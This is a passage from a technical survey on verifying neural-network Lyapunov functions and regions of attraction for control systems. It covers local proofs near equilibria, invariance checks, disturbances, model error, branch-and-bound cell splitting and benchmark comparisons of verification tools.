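Wu and colleagues leave out a small box around the origin, where every coordinate is smaller than ε in absolute value. Everywhere else in the region, V must be positive and fall by more than a fixed amount ζ per step. They assume that the plant, the controller and V are Lipschitz continuous, and that the controller's output at the origin is close to the input that holds the plant there. They also need a sublevel set whose states all have successors inside the region.

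A trajectory that starts in this sublevel set reaches the small box within about V(x₀)/ζ steps, because otherwise V would become negative. It may leave the box again, but Lipschitz continuity limits how far it can move in one step, so V is then at most a constant times ε. V then falls until the state is back in the box. After first reaching the box, the trajectory therefore stays in a small sublevel set around the origin. That set shrinks with ε, but each smaller ε needs a new check.

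In the running example with V(x) = |x|, V decreases by a margin of at least 0.002 per step wherever |x| ≥ 0.01. This margin gives a bound of about 500 steps to get from |x| = 1 to the excluded region |x| < 0.01, although 21 steps are always enough.

The theorem allows any behaviour inside the box that keeps the state close. Shrinking the faulty system h from the first section by a factor of 100 gives x⁺ = h(100x)/100. The scaled system differs from f only between −0.0059 and −0.0051, so it passes every check on 0.01 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. But it has a second equilibrium at −0.0053125, and the trajectory from −0.0053125/0.8³, about −0.0104, reaches this equilibrium after three steps and stays there.

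### Local proofs near the equilibrium

A separate argument for the states near the origin can turn convergence to a neighbourhood into convergence to the equilibrium. The simplest one applies when f and V are both ReLU networks. The change D(x) = V(f(x)) − V(x) is then piecewise affine with D(0) = 0. For any x in a small enough box around the origin, the piece containing x also contains the origin, so D(tx) = tD(x) for t between 0 and 1. If D is negative on the surface of the box, it is therefore negative everywhere inside except at the origin.

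The software has to confirm that the box is small enough. It is small enough if every neuron of the combined network that is unstable on the box has an input of exactly zero at the origin. In the running example, all unstable neurons meet this condition, so checking D at 0.01 and −0.01 is enough to cover the whole interval between them. The shrunken faulty system doesn't meet it, because the neurons that form its tent switch at −0.0051, −0.0055 and −0.0059.

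For smooth dynamics, the usual tool is a quadratic V. Suppose f is differentiable at the origin and write f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of derivatives there and |g(x)| ≤ C|x|² nearby. If all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below one, then for any positive definite matrix Q there is a positive definite P with AᵀPA − P = −Q. With V(x) = xᵀPx, the change in one step is

V(f(x)) − V(x) = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀAᵀPg(x) + g(x)ᵀPg(x).

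The first term shrinks like |x|², while the other two shrink at least as fast as |x|³ and |x|⁴. The first term therefore dominates near the origin, and bounds on P and C give an explicit radius within which V falls. For example, f(x) = 0.9x + x² and V(x) = x² give a change of −0.19x² + 1.8x³ + x⁴, which is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 0.1. The radius can't be larger because 0.1 is an equilibrium.

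Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, use the same idea in continuous time. Their V is (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx, where φ is a network, so V is positive away from the origin whatever the weights. They assume f has continuous second derivatives and choose P so that V provably decreases near the origin. dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, checks the remaining states.

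Linearisation is inconclusive when the slowest directions of the system have no linear decay. It also doesn't apply directly when a ReLU switches at the origin, as in the running example, because A does not exist, but the scaling argument covers that case.

### Anchoring the candidate

*Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (Liu, 2026) builds the proof of decrease near the origin into the form of the candidate Lyapunov function. The method applies to differential equations ẋ = f(x) and assumes that f has a simpler leading part f_d near the origin. This f_d is homogeneous of degree d, so multiplying x by r multiplies f_d by rᵈ, and the origin must be asymptotically stable for ẋ = f_d(x). The size of the remainder f − f_d must be at most a constant times |x| to the power d + δ, with δ > 0. A stable linearisation is the special case d = 1.

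The candidate multiplies a proven Lyapunov function for f_d, called the anchor, by a positive correction:

H(x) = V_p(x)·exp(N(x) − N(0)),

where V_p is the anchor and N is a tanh network. H is zero only at the origin for every choice of weights. Near the origin the correction is close to one. It adds a term to the rate of change of H that shrinks one power of |x| faster than the decrease from V_p, so H falls near the origin for every choice of weights.

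To find out how near, Liu divides the rate of change of H by H and by |x| to the power d − 1. This removes the factors that vanish at the origin. Consider ẋ = −x + x² with the anchor x², and suppose that the derivative of N is at most 3 in size. The scaled rate is then at most

−2 + 2|x| + 3|x|(1 + |x|),

which is negative for |x| < 1/3. Software only needs to check the states further out, where the margin doesn't vanish.

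Liu applies the method to two planar systems. The first is a model of two electrical machines. dReal verified the region in 1,045 seconds using 48 parallel jobs, and α,β-CROWN verified it in 20 seconds on a graphics processor. In the second, the lowest-order terms of f are cubic, so the linearisation is zero and a quadratic local proof isn't available. dReal took 346 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 53. For a third system, with ten state variables, Liu only tested samples. All of the roughly 500,000 sampled states inside the candidate region satisfied the condition, but Liu describes this as numerical evidence, not a certificate.

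### Trajectories that leave the region

Decrease on a region D proves nothing about states outside D. Change the running example to

f(x) = −0.4·ReLU(x) − 0.8·ReLU(−x) − 1.2·ReLU(−x − 0.3),

which differs from the original only below −0.3. Suppose the cells cover D = [−0.3, 1]. V(x) = |x| falls at every state in D except the origin. But the state 1 moves to −0.4, which is outside D, and then to −0.44, −0.52, −0.68 and −1, moving further away at every step. The first step reduces V from 1 to 0.4, so the decrease condition gives no warning.

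The Lyapunov theorem rules out such jumps by requiring that f map the sublevel set S, the states of D with V(x) ≤ c, into D. In the example, the most negative successor of a state in S is −0.4c when c ≥ 0.6. This successor stays in D as long as c ≤ 0.75, so every trajectory that starts in [−0.3, 0.75] converges.

Software can choose c using the enclosures it has already computed. It records the smallest V on each cell whose enclosed image is not entirely inside D, then sets c below all of these values. A loose enclosure makes c smaller but never makes the result wrong. The software treats cells that failed the decrease test the same way, except those near the origin that a local proof covers.

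Wu and colleagues compute c differently. They bound how far one step can move any state in the region, then find the smallest V among the states outside the region but within that distance. Any c below this minimum works, because a successor outside the region would have a higher V than is possible. For D = [−0.3, 1], where one step reaches no lower than −0.4, this rule limits c to just under 0.3. It is stricter than checking f(S) because it also excludes values of V that only steps from states outside S could produce.

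A jump out of S is possible only if S touches the edge of D or consists of several separate pieces. Suppose V is above c on the whole edge of D, and let S₀ be the connected piece of the sublevel set that contains the origin. Because f is continuous, f(S₀) is also connected, and it contains f(0) = 0. V is at most c on f(S₀), so f(S₀) can't cross the edge of D, and every trajectory that starts in S₀ stays there. This argument doesn't require an image enclosure, but it requires V to decrease on all of S₀, including near the origin, and the software must be able to distinguish S₀ from the other pieces.

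In continuous time the state moves along an unbroken path, so it can leave a region only by crossing its edge. Liu therefore only checks that V exceeds c on the edge. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove without a Lyapunov function that trajectories never leave a box. They bound the velocity perpendicular to each face and check that it never points outwards. If the bounds are exact, a box that fails this check lets some trajectory out. In discrete time the check must cover the whole box, because a map that sends both ends of [−1, 1] to zero may still send 0.5 to 2.

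A trajectory that stays in a box need not converge. Harapanahalli and colleagues obtain convergence by treating the box's corners as the state of a larger system. A single trajectory of that system can give a nested family of boxes that shrink to an attracting set. Harapanahalli and colleagues apply the method in transformed coordinates when boxes fit the system poorly. They demonstrate it on a system with eight state variables.

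### Entering a region that is already proven

Once a region A is known to lie in the region of attraction, reachable sets can enlarge it without checking another decrease condition. If every state in a cell X is in A after k steps, every trajectory from X converges. For instance, the cell [−1, −0.5] of the original running example fails the one-step set-to-set test. But if A = [−0.1, 0.1], eleven steps take the cell to [−0.086, −0.043], which is inside A. X doesn't have to be a sublevel set, so this method can cover corners that the level sets of V miss.

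The enclosures must be tight over all k steps. In the rotation example, the exact image after ten steps fits inside a proven box of radius 0.35, but by then the recursive boxes are far too large to prove anything. If a recursive analysis succeeds, every state in its intermediate enclosures also converges, because each enclosure contains the image of the whole previous one. This isn't true of one-shot enclosures, which may contain unreachable states that never enter A.

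Serry and colleagues replace the k-step enclosure with a decrease condition on a ring. Suppose the set where a function ν is at most c₁ is already proven. On the ring of states with ν between c₁ and c₂, they require that ν falls by at least ε per step and that the next state stays in the domain. A trajectory starting in the ring then takes at most about (c₂ − c₁)/ε steps to enter the proven set, so the set where ν ≤ c₂ is proven as well.

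They then repeat the step with a trained network ω in place of the earlier function. The region already proven must contain every state with ω ≤ ω₁, and ω must decrease on the ring of states where it lies between ω₁ and a larger value ω₂. Where ω ≤ ω₁, it may increase, provided that one step never takes it above ω₂. An ellipsoid from a local proof can therefore be the starting point for a network with better-shaped level sets, and the network never has to satisfy the decrease condition at the equilibrium.

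### Regions of attraction under disturbances

When a disturbance acts on the system, a region of attraction must hold for every possible successor of a state. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) covers systems without disturbances. It derives an equation whose solution gives the exact set of states that converge without violating the constraints, trains a network to approximate that solution, and verifies the result with α,β-CROWN or dReal.

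Serry and colleagues do this for systems with a bounded disturbance, using the set-based value functions mentioned earlier. For each starting state x, they take the reachable set under all disturbances at every step. At each step they multiply the largest value of α on this set, where α measures distance from the attracting set, by the largest value of a penalty that becomes infinite at the edge of the safe region. If s(x) is the sum of these products over all steps, their function is

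W(x) = 1 − exp(−s(x)).

The sum is finite exactly when every disturbed trajectory from x stays safe and converges. The states with W < 1 therefore make up the whole robust domain of attraction, and W is a Lyapunov function under every disturbance.

To train a network on W, they approximate the reachable sets by simulating 1,000 random disturbance sequences per state, or 3,000 in one example. These samples can miss the worst disturbance, but this doesn't affect soundness because α,β-CROWN later checks the conditions for every state and every disturbance in the given sets.

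They compared their networks, which were trained with the disturbance, with networks trained on the undisturbed dynamics. The test systems were a two-machine power system, a system that converges slowly, and a rigid rod with a motor, none with more than three state variables. When the check ignored the disturbance, the networks trained without it had the larger certified regions. When the check included the disturbance, those networks failed verification for the power system and the rod. The networks trained with it passed on all three systems, in 19 to 43 seconds, and had the largest certified regions. Ellipsoids from quadratic functions also passed on all three.

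One likely reason for the failures is that a function describing the whole domain of attraction decreases only slightly near the equilibrium and near the edge of the domain. Without a disturbance, W falls in one step by (exp(p) − 1)(1 − W), where p is the first term of the sum. The first factor goes to zero at the equilibrium. The second goes to zero at the edge of the domain, so even a small disturbance can reverse the decrease there.

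### When the plant differs from the network

A certificate for a learned network applies to the network. Let F be the true plant and suppose that |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε throughout the region. If L is a Lipschitz constant of V, then

V(F(x)) ≤ V(f(x)) + Lε.

V therefore decreases along the plant's trajectories wherever the margin V(x) − V(f(x)) exceeds Lε. The set-to-set test can instead enlarge the enclosed image by ε in every direction and find the largest V on the enlarged set. This is never stricter than adding Lε and is often less strict, because V rarely rises at its fastest rate in every direction. The check that trajectories stay in D needs the same allowance. With ε = 0.01, the largest c in the earlier example falls from 0.75 to 0.725.

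With a constant ε, the proof fails near the equilibrium, because the margin goes to zero there and Lε doesn't. In the original running example, L = 1 and the margin is 0.2|x| for negative states, so with ε = 0.01 the margin exceeds Lε only if |x| > 0.05. A better test couldn't remove this gap, because some plants that satisfy the error bound don't converge to the origin. One is F(x) = f(x) − 0.01, whose equilibrium is at −0.05. Even if we know that the plant's equilibrium is at the origin, the plant might multiply small negative states by 1.1, which would make the origin unstable. This changes the next state by 0.3|x|, which is within the bound for |x| ≤ 0.033.

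The check still proves that trajectories starting in [−1, 1] end up near the origin. Every plant within the bound satisfies |F(x)| ≤ 0.8|x| + 0.01, so after k steps the state is at most 0.05 + 0.8ᵏ from the origin. For any r > 0.05, the state therefore eventually stays within r of the origin.

The proof can still hold when the model error is proportional to |x|. If |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ η|x|, the allowance Lη|x| shrinks with the margin, and in the example every state converges if η < 0.2. At η = 0.2, the plant could be F(x) = x for negative x, so negative states would never move. The error bound holds if the plant and the model have the same equilibrium and F − f has Lipschitz constant η. As with the decrease condition, establishing this from measurements at sampled states also requires a bound on how fast the plant's behaviour can vary.

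An error proportional to the state is still too large for systems that converge more slowly than exponentially. One example from Serry and colleagues multiplies the state by cos(|x|²) − w|x|², where w lies between 1 and 2. Close to the origin this factor is about 1 − w|x|². Adding an error of 0.01x makes the factor larger than one for every state within about 0.07 of the origin, whatever the value of w, so those states move outwards. The error must shrink faster than the decay, which is why Liu requires a remainder of higher order than the leading part. The cubic example in that paper has remainder terms that push the state directly away from the origin, but they are of fifth and seventh order, so the cubic terms outweigh them near the origin.

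Disturbance sets can also represent model error, with the same limitation. In all four examples of Serry and colleagues, the disturbance changes a parameter such as damping or the position of a pivot, and its effect vanishes at the origin. A constant error would move the equilibrium itself, and trajectories could then converge only to a set of states around it. Their theory covers such sets, but they note that finding a first proven region around one is difficult in general and describe systematic methods for it as an open problem.

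Errors also accumulate over several steps. If f has Lipschitz constant K, the plant's state after k steps can differ from the model's by up to ε(1 + K + … + Kᵏ⁻¹). For K = 0.8 this bound never exceeds 5ε, but for K = 1.2 and ten steps it is about 26ε. A test over several steps therefore needs a larger allowance for model error than a one-step test, although it may have a larger margin.

Training a model to be stable doesn't remove the difference between the model and the plant either. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* that a network that learns from a stable system need not be stable. They correct the output of an arbitrary network using a Lyapunov function learned at the same time. The resulting continuous-time model is stable at the origin by construction, and its region of attraction is exactly the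 set where that function is below one. They prove that such models can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium on its region of attraction. But for a particular trained model, the exact region is that of the model, and transferring it to the plant requires a bound on F − f.

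## Splitting the region into cells and what it costs

Each test for decrease covers one cell, so a proof for a whole region also depends on how the software chooses the cells. The test can fail on a large cell even where V decreases at every state, and smaller cells require more tests. The choice of cells often determines whether a check takes seconds or never finishes.

### Uniform grids

The simplest scheme divides the region into equal cells fixed in advance. The sampling check of Richards and colleagues does this if its samples form a regular grid. The margin it requires is proportional to the Lipschitz constant L and the grid spacing, so it is the same everywhere, and the state where the Lyapunov function decreases least determines the spacing for the whole region. This state is usually next to the excluded neighbourhood of the origin.

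On the negative side of the running example, where L = 0.6, a cell [−b, −a] passes if b < 2a, as found earlier. If the check has to reach |x| = 0.01, the innermost cell must be narrower than 0.01. A uniform grid uses that width out to −1, which takes 100 cells, although the outermost cell could be almost 0.5 wide.

L is often too large as well. The exact constant 0.6 is easy to find here because f has a short formula. For a larger network, the simplest method is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers, which in the example gives 1.2 for f instead of 0.8. Adding the constants of V(f(x)) and V(x) then gives L = 2.2, and a cell passes only if b < 1.2a. The table shows how many cells cover the negative side for an excluded neighbourhood of radius 0.01 or 0.001.

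| Method | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cells, L = 2.2 | 496 | 4,996 |
| Equal cells, L = 0.6 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cells that grow with distance, L = 2.2 | 26 | 38 |
| Cells that grow with distance, L = 0.6 | 7 | 10 |
| Joint test with linear bounds | 1 | 1 |

Making the neighbourhood ten times smaller requires ten times as many cells if they are all the same size, but only a few more if their sizes can vary.

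The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Take x⁺ = 0.9x on the box where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, with V(x) equal to the largest coordinate in absolute value. Adding the Lipschitz constants of V(f(x)) and V(x) gives L = 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, and the margin is 0.1·V(x). If the check leaves out the states with V(x) < 0.1, a uniform grid needs about 180 cells along each axis. That is 32,400 cells for two state variables, a billion for four and 3.4·10¹³ for six. At a million cells per second, the six-variable check would take more than a year. Doubling the cell width each time the distance from the origin doubles reduces that count to about 6.5 billion, still a lot for such a simple system. The counts are this high mainly because L is too large. The change in V is exactly −0.1·V(x), so its true Lipschitz constant is 0.1, but adding the two constants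 ignores the link between V(f(x)) and V(x).

### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound uses the bounds to decide where small cells are needed. It keeps a list of cells, initially just the whole region, and repeats these steps.

1. Take a cell from the list and compute an upper bound on V(f(x)) − V(x) over it.
2. If the bound is negative, discard the cell, because V falls at every state in it.
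3. Otherwise, search the cell for a state at which V does not fall. A common method starts from a few states and moves each one in the direction that raises V(f(x)) − V(x), pulling it back whenever it leaves the cell. If the search finds a violation, the candidate fails and the loop stops.
4. If the search finds nothing, cut the cell into two and put both parts on the list.

An empty list proves the decrease condition on the region. If time runs out first, the result is undecided.

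The faulty system h from the first section shows the loop at work. For negative x, h(x) is also negative, so the change in |x| over one step is 0.2x + 5T(x), where

T(x) = ReLU(−x − 0.51) − 2·ReLU(−x − 0.55) + ReLU(−x − 0.59)

is the tent. Suppose the software bounds this expression with chords and the usual lower slopes, and in step 3 evaluates only the centre of the cell.

| Cell | Upper bound | Change at the centre | Result |
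|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.01] | 4.3 | −0.101 | split |
| [−0.505, −0.01] | −0.002 | not needed | discarded |
| [−1, −0.505] | 0.349 | −0.151 | split |
| [−1, −0.7525] | −0.151 | not needed | discarded |
| [−0.7525, −0.505] | 0.349 | −0.126 | split |
| [−0.7525, −0.62875] | −0.126 | not needed | discarded |
| [−0.62875, −0.505] | 0.349 | +0.002 | violation |

At the centre of the last cell, V rises from 0.5669 to 0.5691. The loop finds this fault after evaluating four states, while the earlier grid of twenty samples missed it. Each discarded cell shrinks the region left to search, so later samples fall closer to the tent. The bound is 0.349 on three cells because they share the endpoint −0.505, where the lower line for ReLU(−x − 0.55) has slope 1 and is 0.045 too low.

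The loop stops after finitely many steps if the largest change in V over the region is below zero and the error in the bounds goes to zero as the cells shrink. If the largest change is zero, the loop may run forever, because any cell containing a state where the change is zero has an upper bound of at least zero. The equilibrium is such a state, so the loop cannot finish on a region that contains it.

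### Splitting states or neurons

In the example, the software cuts the set of states into cells, which tightens the bounds on every neuron and on any sines or products in the plant's equations. But halving a cell's width in all d directions produces 2ᵈ smaller cells, or 4 for two state variables, 64 for six and 1,024 for ten. It therefore helps to cut only in the directions that matter for the test. In the earlier example with V(x) = |x₁| + |x₂|, the cell [0.5, 1] × [−0.5, 0.5] failed the joint test with an upper bound of 0.40, and cutting it at x₂ = 0 gave two cells that pass. Cutting it at x₁ = 0.75 instead lowers the bound to 0.375 on one half and leaves it at 0.40 on the other.

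The alternative is to split neurons, as the exact methods described earlier do. This gives at most 2ᵏ cases for k unstable neurons, regardless of the number of state variables. Ten unstable neurons give at most 1,024 cases, while cutting each side of a six-dimensional cell into eight parts gives 262,144 cells. The advantage disappears when hundreds of neurons are unstable, or when most of the error comes from a nonlinear plant.

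Each case also adds an inequality that the software has to use in its bounds. For the first cell of the table, the chords and lower slopes give the upper bound −4.345x − 0.045 on the change in V, which is 4.3 at x = −1. Suppose the middle neuron of the tent is off, so 0.55 + x ≥ 0. In this case, adding β(0.55 + x) for any β ≥ 0 keeps the upper bound valid. With β = 4.345 the terms in x cancel, and the bound falls to 2.34. β-CROWN, the method behind the β in α,β-CROWN, optimises such multipliers for all split neurons together.

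The bound of 2.34 is still loose because the chords cover the whole cell [−1, −0.01]. The new inequality restricts x to [−0.55, −0.01], and recomputing the chords on this interval lowers the bound to 0.09, at x = −0.55. This is the exact maximum, so a single neuron split finds the worst violation. Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN, likewise uses inequalities to shrink a cell and then tightens the neuron bounds inside it. The α,β-CROWN team describes it in the competition report of Kaulen and colleagues as useful for splitting both states and neurons.

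In that report, PyRAT splits states for small networks and neurons for large ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once. Input splitting isn't always faster, even for systems with few state variables. In *Hyperlyve*, α,β-CROWN was faster with its ordinary branching than with input splitting on Lyapunov functions for systems with two to ten states.

### From mixed-integer programs to bound propagation

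The mixed-integer solvers described earlier also use branch and bound, branching on whether each neuron is on or off. *Hyperlyve* lists *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) among the works that encode the Lyapunov conditions in this way, as Wu and colleagues also did. The drawback is that a solver may need to solve many linear programs.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) instead uses bound propagation and α,β-CROWN. Linear bounds are usually looser on each cell than a solver's answer, but a graphics processor can bound thousands of cells at once. Bound propagation also suits smooth Lyapunov functions, which have no on/off patterns to enumerate. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools in the competition are converging on linear bound propagation on graphics processors combined with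 branch and bound.

### Results on Lyapunov benchmarks

The 2025 competition included a benchmark called LSNC-ReLU, for Lyapunov-stable neural control. It uses a controller, a Lyapunov function V and a small ReLU network that approximates the dynamics of a planar quadrotor with six state variables. The task in each instance is to check whether the stability condition holds on a ring of states where V lies between two randomly chosen values. A ring that excludes small values of V avoids the difficulty at the equilibrium.

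Kaulen and colleagues report a result for only one tool, α,β-CROWN, which solved all 80 instances, proving 68 and refuting 12. The tool's own team had proposed the benchmark. The benchmark was in the extended track, for those that fewer than half of the teams voted for. The result shows that such checks are feasible with six state variables, but it doesn't compare tools.

A related benchmark, cersyve, had more entrants and involves checking safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. Each certificate must respect the system's constraints and define a set that trajectories never leave. Of the twelve instances, α,β-CROWN solved all, NeuralSAT ten, PyRAT eight, SobolBox six and NNV three. CORA solved eleven but gave one wrong answer, and the 150-point penalty reduced its score to zero.

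The available figures for Clip-and-Verify's effect on the Lyapunov benchmark are second-hand. The numbers below come from Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page that collects published results.

| Method | Time (s) | Subproblems | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 115.3 | 142.3 million | 40 |
| Clip-and-Verify, relaxed clipping | 99.1 | 92.4 million | 40 |
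| Clip-and-Verify, complete clipping | 84.3 | 5.3 million | 40 |
| PyRAT | 90.4 | not listed | 15 |

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 27 but the time by only 27%, so each subproblem took about twenty times as long. Counts of subproblems can therefore exaggerate a gain in speed. The α,β-CROWN team claims to have cut both problem size and running time by over 50% for a different set of Lyapunov functions. Wizwand's figures are not comparable with the competition's, since they probably cover different instances (40 properties proved against 68).

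Rounding can also affect results when the margin is small. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore published a second ranking that accepts counterexamples within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Under this rule, NeuralSAT gave 12 wrong answers and CORA gave 18 on a benchmark designed to test soundness. Near an equilibrium, the margin can be smaller than such a tolerance.

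### Enumerating the Lyapunov function first

Because *Hyperlyve* uses the activation regions of V as its cells, it in effect splits all the neurons of V and none of the neurons of f. On a region where V has gradient g, it only has to bound g·f(x). The current *Hyperlyve* computes this bound with a sound branch-and-bound method instead of the SHGO search described earlier.

For each region, the software first runs a quick local search for a violation, starting from the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. If this finds nothing, it draws a box around the region and computes an affine upper bound on g·f(x) over the box. The region is usually slanted, so the box also contains many states outside it. If the bound is not negative on the whole box, the software therefore uses a linear program to find the bound's maximum over the region alone. If this is still inconclusive, it cuts the box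 in two and repeats the process. The proof of completeness allows the loop to run without limit. It also does not cover the case where g·f(x) is negative inside a region but approaches zero at its boundary, where the loop may never end.

The most informative comparison gave α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck the same Lyapunov functions, dynamics and domains as *Hyperlyve*. *Hyperlyve* names these two tools as the winner and runner-up of the 2026 competition. Both had a graphics processor and received each check as one large problem, while *Hyperlyve* used 64 processor cores. The table gives times in seconds for valid Lyapunov functions, with a one-hour limit.

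| System | States | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar polynomial system | 2 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Pendulum with network controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-link arm with network controller | 4 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 139.7 | over 1 h | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 21.8 | over 1 h | 3.4 |
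| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 3.2 to 3.3 |

Enumeration helped most on the problems that were hardest for the other tools, though Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz system. However, the test suits *Hyperlyve*, because a smooth V would not have the jumps in gradient that make large cells hard for the other two tools. The epidemic functions also had few regions, with only 107 for the ten-state function in the team's training runs, so these results don't show that the method can handle complicated functions of ten variables.

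### Finding and checking a Lyapunov function

A second comparison covers both training and checking a Lyapunov function. Fossil trains small networks with square activations, so V is a polynomial, and checks them with dReal. LyZNet combines a quadratic function with a network and also uses dReal. The method of Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) estimates the region of attraction from Zubov's equation, whose solution describes that region exactly, and then checks the result with α,β-CROWN. For this method, the table gives the estimation time followed by the checking time. All times are in seconds, and a dash means the test was not run.

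| System | States | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar polynomial system | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 258 + 152 | 8.3 |
| Same system, domain ten times as wide | 2 | over 1 h | 175 | over 1 h | 19 |
| Pendulum with network controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 395 + 200 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | over 1 h | 251 | 269 + 156 | 43 |
| Two-link arm with network controller | 4 | over 1 h | over 1 h | no valid result | 3,194 |
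| Epidemic model | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | – | 7.0 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 112 | – | – | 10.3 |
| Epidemic model | 7 | 642 | – | – | 13 |
| Epidemic model | 8 | over 1 h | – | – | 30 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | over 1 h | – | – | 77 |

Fossil was the fastest tool on the smallest epidemic models but timed out on those with eight or more states. The number of regions explains little of *Hyperlyve*'s own times. The function for the Lorenz system had 10,868 regions and took 43 seconds, while the function for the arm had 3,010 and took 3,194 seconds. The arm has more complicated dynamics, with trigonometric functions and a controller of four layers of 64 tanh neurons. Checking a valid function for the arm once takes 143 seconds, so the 3,194 seconds could include at most 22 such checks, even if training took no time.

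*Hyperlyve* is the source of all these tests, including those of the other tools. It reports averages over successful runs only, which hides failures. With six and seven states, for instance, Fossil succeeded in only four out of five runs. The networks also differ in size. For the pendulum, *Hyperlyve* used two layers of eight neurons, and Li and colleagues' method used two layers of 40. *Hyperlyve* chose the sizes for the other tools to match those used for similar systems in the tools' original papers.

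The tools also exclude neighbourhoods of different sizes around the origin. *Hyperlyve* excludes the states whose coordinates are all below 10⁻⁶ in absolute value. The corresponding radius is about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil, 10⁻² for LyZNet and 0.1, after rescaling, for Li and colleagues. Shrinking the neighbourhood from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ adds about 13 shells, each covering a doubling of the distance from the origin, so the check takes longer but is still possible.

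Often a short argument could cover the remaining states near the origin. Suppose that every region of V that touches the small box has a vertex at the origin, so V is linear along every ray inside the box. Let h be the radius of the box, and suppose g·f(x) ≤ −mh on its surface. If f differs from its linear part by at most C‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the largest coordinate in absolute value, then for 0 < t ≤ 1

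g·f(tx) ≤ −th(m − 2|g|Ch).

V therefore decreases everywhere in the box except at the origin if h < m/(2|g|C). With m = 0.01, |g| = 1 and C = 10, any h below 0.0005 is small enough. The *Hyperlyve* experiments stop at the box and do not include this step.

The certified regions differ in kind as well as in size. LyZNet and Li and colleagues certify a region of attraction, while Fossil and *Hyperlyve* check the conditions on a given domain. The *Hyperlyve* team describes its certified volume as usually much larger, but decrease on a domain does not stop trajectories from leaving it, as the previous section showed. The planar polynomial system is an example:

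ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, with both states between −10 and 10.

From (10, 10), x₂ decays as 10e⁻ᵗ, and x₁ grows until x₂ falls to 1. By then x₁ is about 8,100, far outside the domain. The trajectory returns because this system is globally asymptotically stable, but showing that the Lyapunov function decreases on the box is not enough to prove this, and *Hyperlyve*'s tests do not include a check for a sublevel set inside the domain.

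### Training on counterexamples

The amount of computation a check needs depends on the candidate as well as on the verifier. The set-to-set test needs a number of cells that grows as (1 − ρ)⁻ᵈ, so doubling 1 − ρ, the share of V lost per step, reduces the number of cells by a factor of four for two state variables and 64 for six. Training can aim for a candidate that loses a larger share of V per step.

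The usual method trains a candidate Lyapunov function on sampled states, checks it, adds any violating states to the training data and repeats until the check passes. The checker in *Hyperlyve* returns a violation from every region that has one, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck stop at the first violation. For an early candidate on the Lorenz system, all three tools found a first violation within about two seconds, and *Hyperlyve* had found 221 after 11.8 seconds. For an early candidate on the two-link arm, *Hyperlyve* found 545 in 136 seconds.

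Violations become harder to find as the candidate improves. On a late candidate for the arm, *Hyperlyve* found its first violation after 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds, and Vibecheck found none within an hour. Search time matters because the loop has to check every candidate, including those that fail.

Before retraining, *Hyperlyve* runs a local search from each violating state to find a worse one nearby. It keeps all violations from earlier rounds and adds new random states each time. Its loss function replaces max(0, z) with the smooth function ln(1 + e⁸ᶻ)/8, where z is the rate at which V changes. A state where V falls at rate 0.1 would contribute nothing to the loss under max(0, z), but it contributes 0.046 under the smooth function, so training continues to favor a larger margin.

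Some conditions can be enforced without training. *Hyperlyve* fixes the first layer's biases at zero, so all of that layer's switching surfaces pass through the origin. After each round of training, it also shifts the final bias so that V(0) is exactly zero. It reports that fixing all the first-layer biases made training faster and more reliable than fixing only as many as there are state variables.

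### Training on bounds

A candidate can satisfy the condition at every state and still take a lot of computation to check, because its bounds are loose. Training on samples does not prevent this. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024) instead train on cells, with a loss that penalises those whose certified bound violates the condition. During training they split the cells that remain difficult, so the network and the partition develop together. The controller and Lyapunov function in LSNC-ReLU came from this method, so they may have been easier for α,β-CROWN to verify than ordinary networks would be.

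Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate check when training barrier certificates, which prove safety instead of stability. A barrier certificate B is positive on unsafe states, at most zero on starting states, and decreasing along trajectories wherever B = 0. Trajectories from the starting states therefore can't cross into the unsafe set. Zonotopes enclose the values of B on the unsafe and starting states and its rate of change on the set where B = 0. The loss adds up the amounts by which these enclosures violate the three conditions, so a loss of zero proves that B is a valid certificate.

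The set where B = 0 changes with every training step, so the method finds it again each time with another branch and bound. It cuts the state space into zonotopes, discards those on which B cannot be zero, and trims the rest. Suppose the enclosure of B on a piece is 0.3 + 0.5β with an error of at most 0.1, where β runs from −1 to 1 across the piece. B can be zero only if β lies between −0.8 and −0.4, so the method can discard the other four fifths of the piece. Trimming uses the same idea as clipping, and it makes every training step faster because the work per step grows in proportion to the number of pieces.

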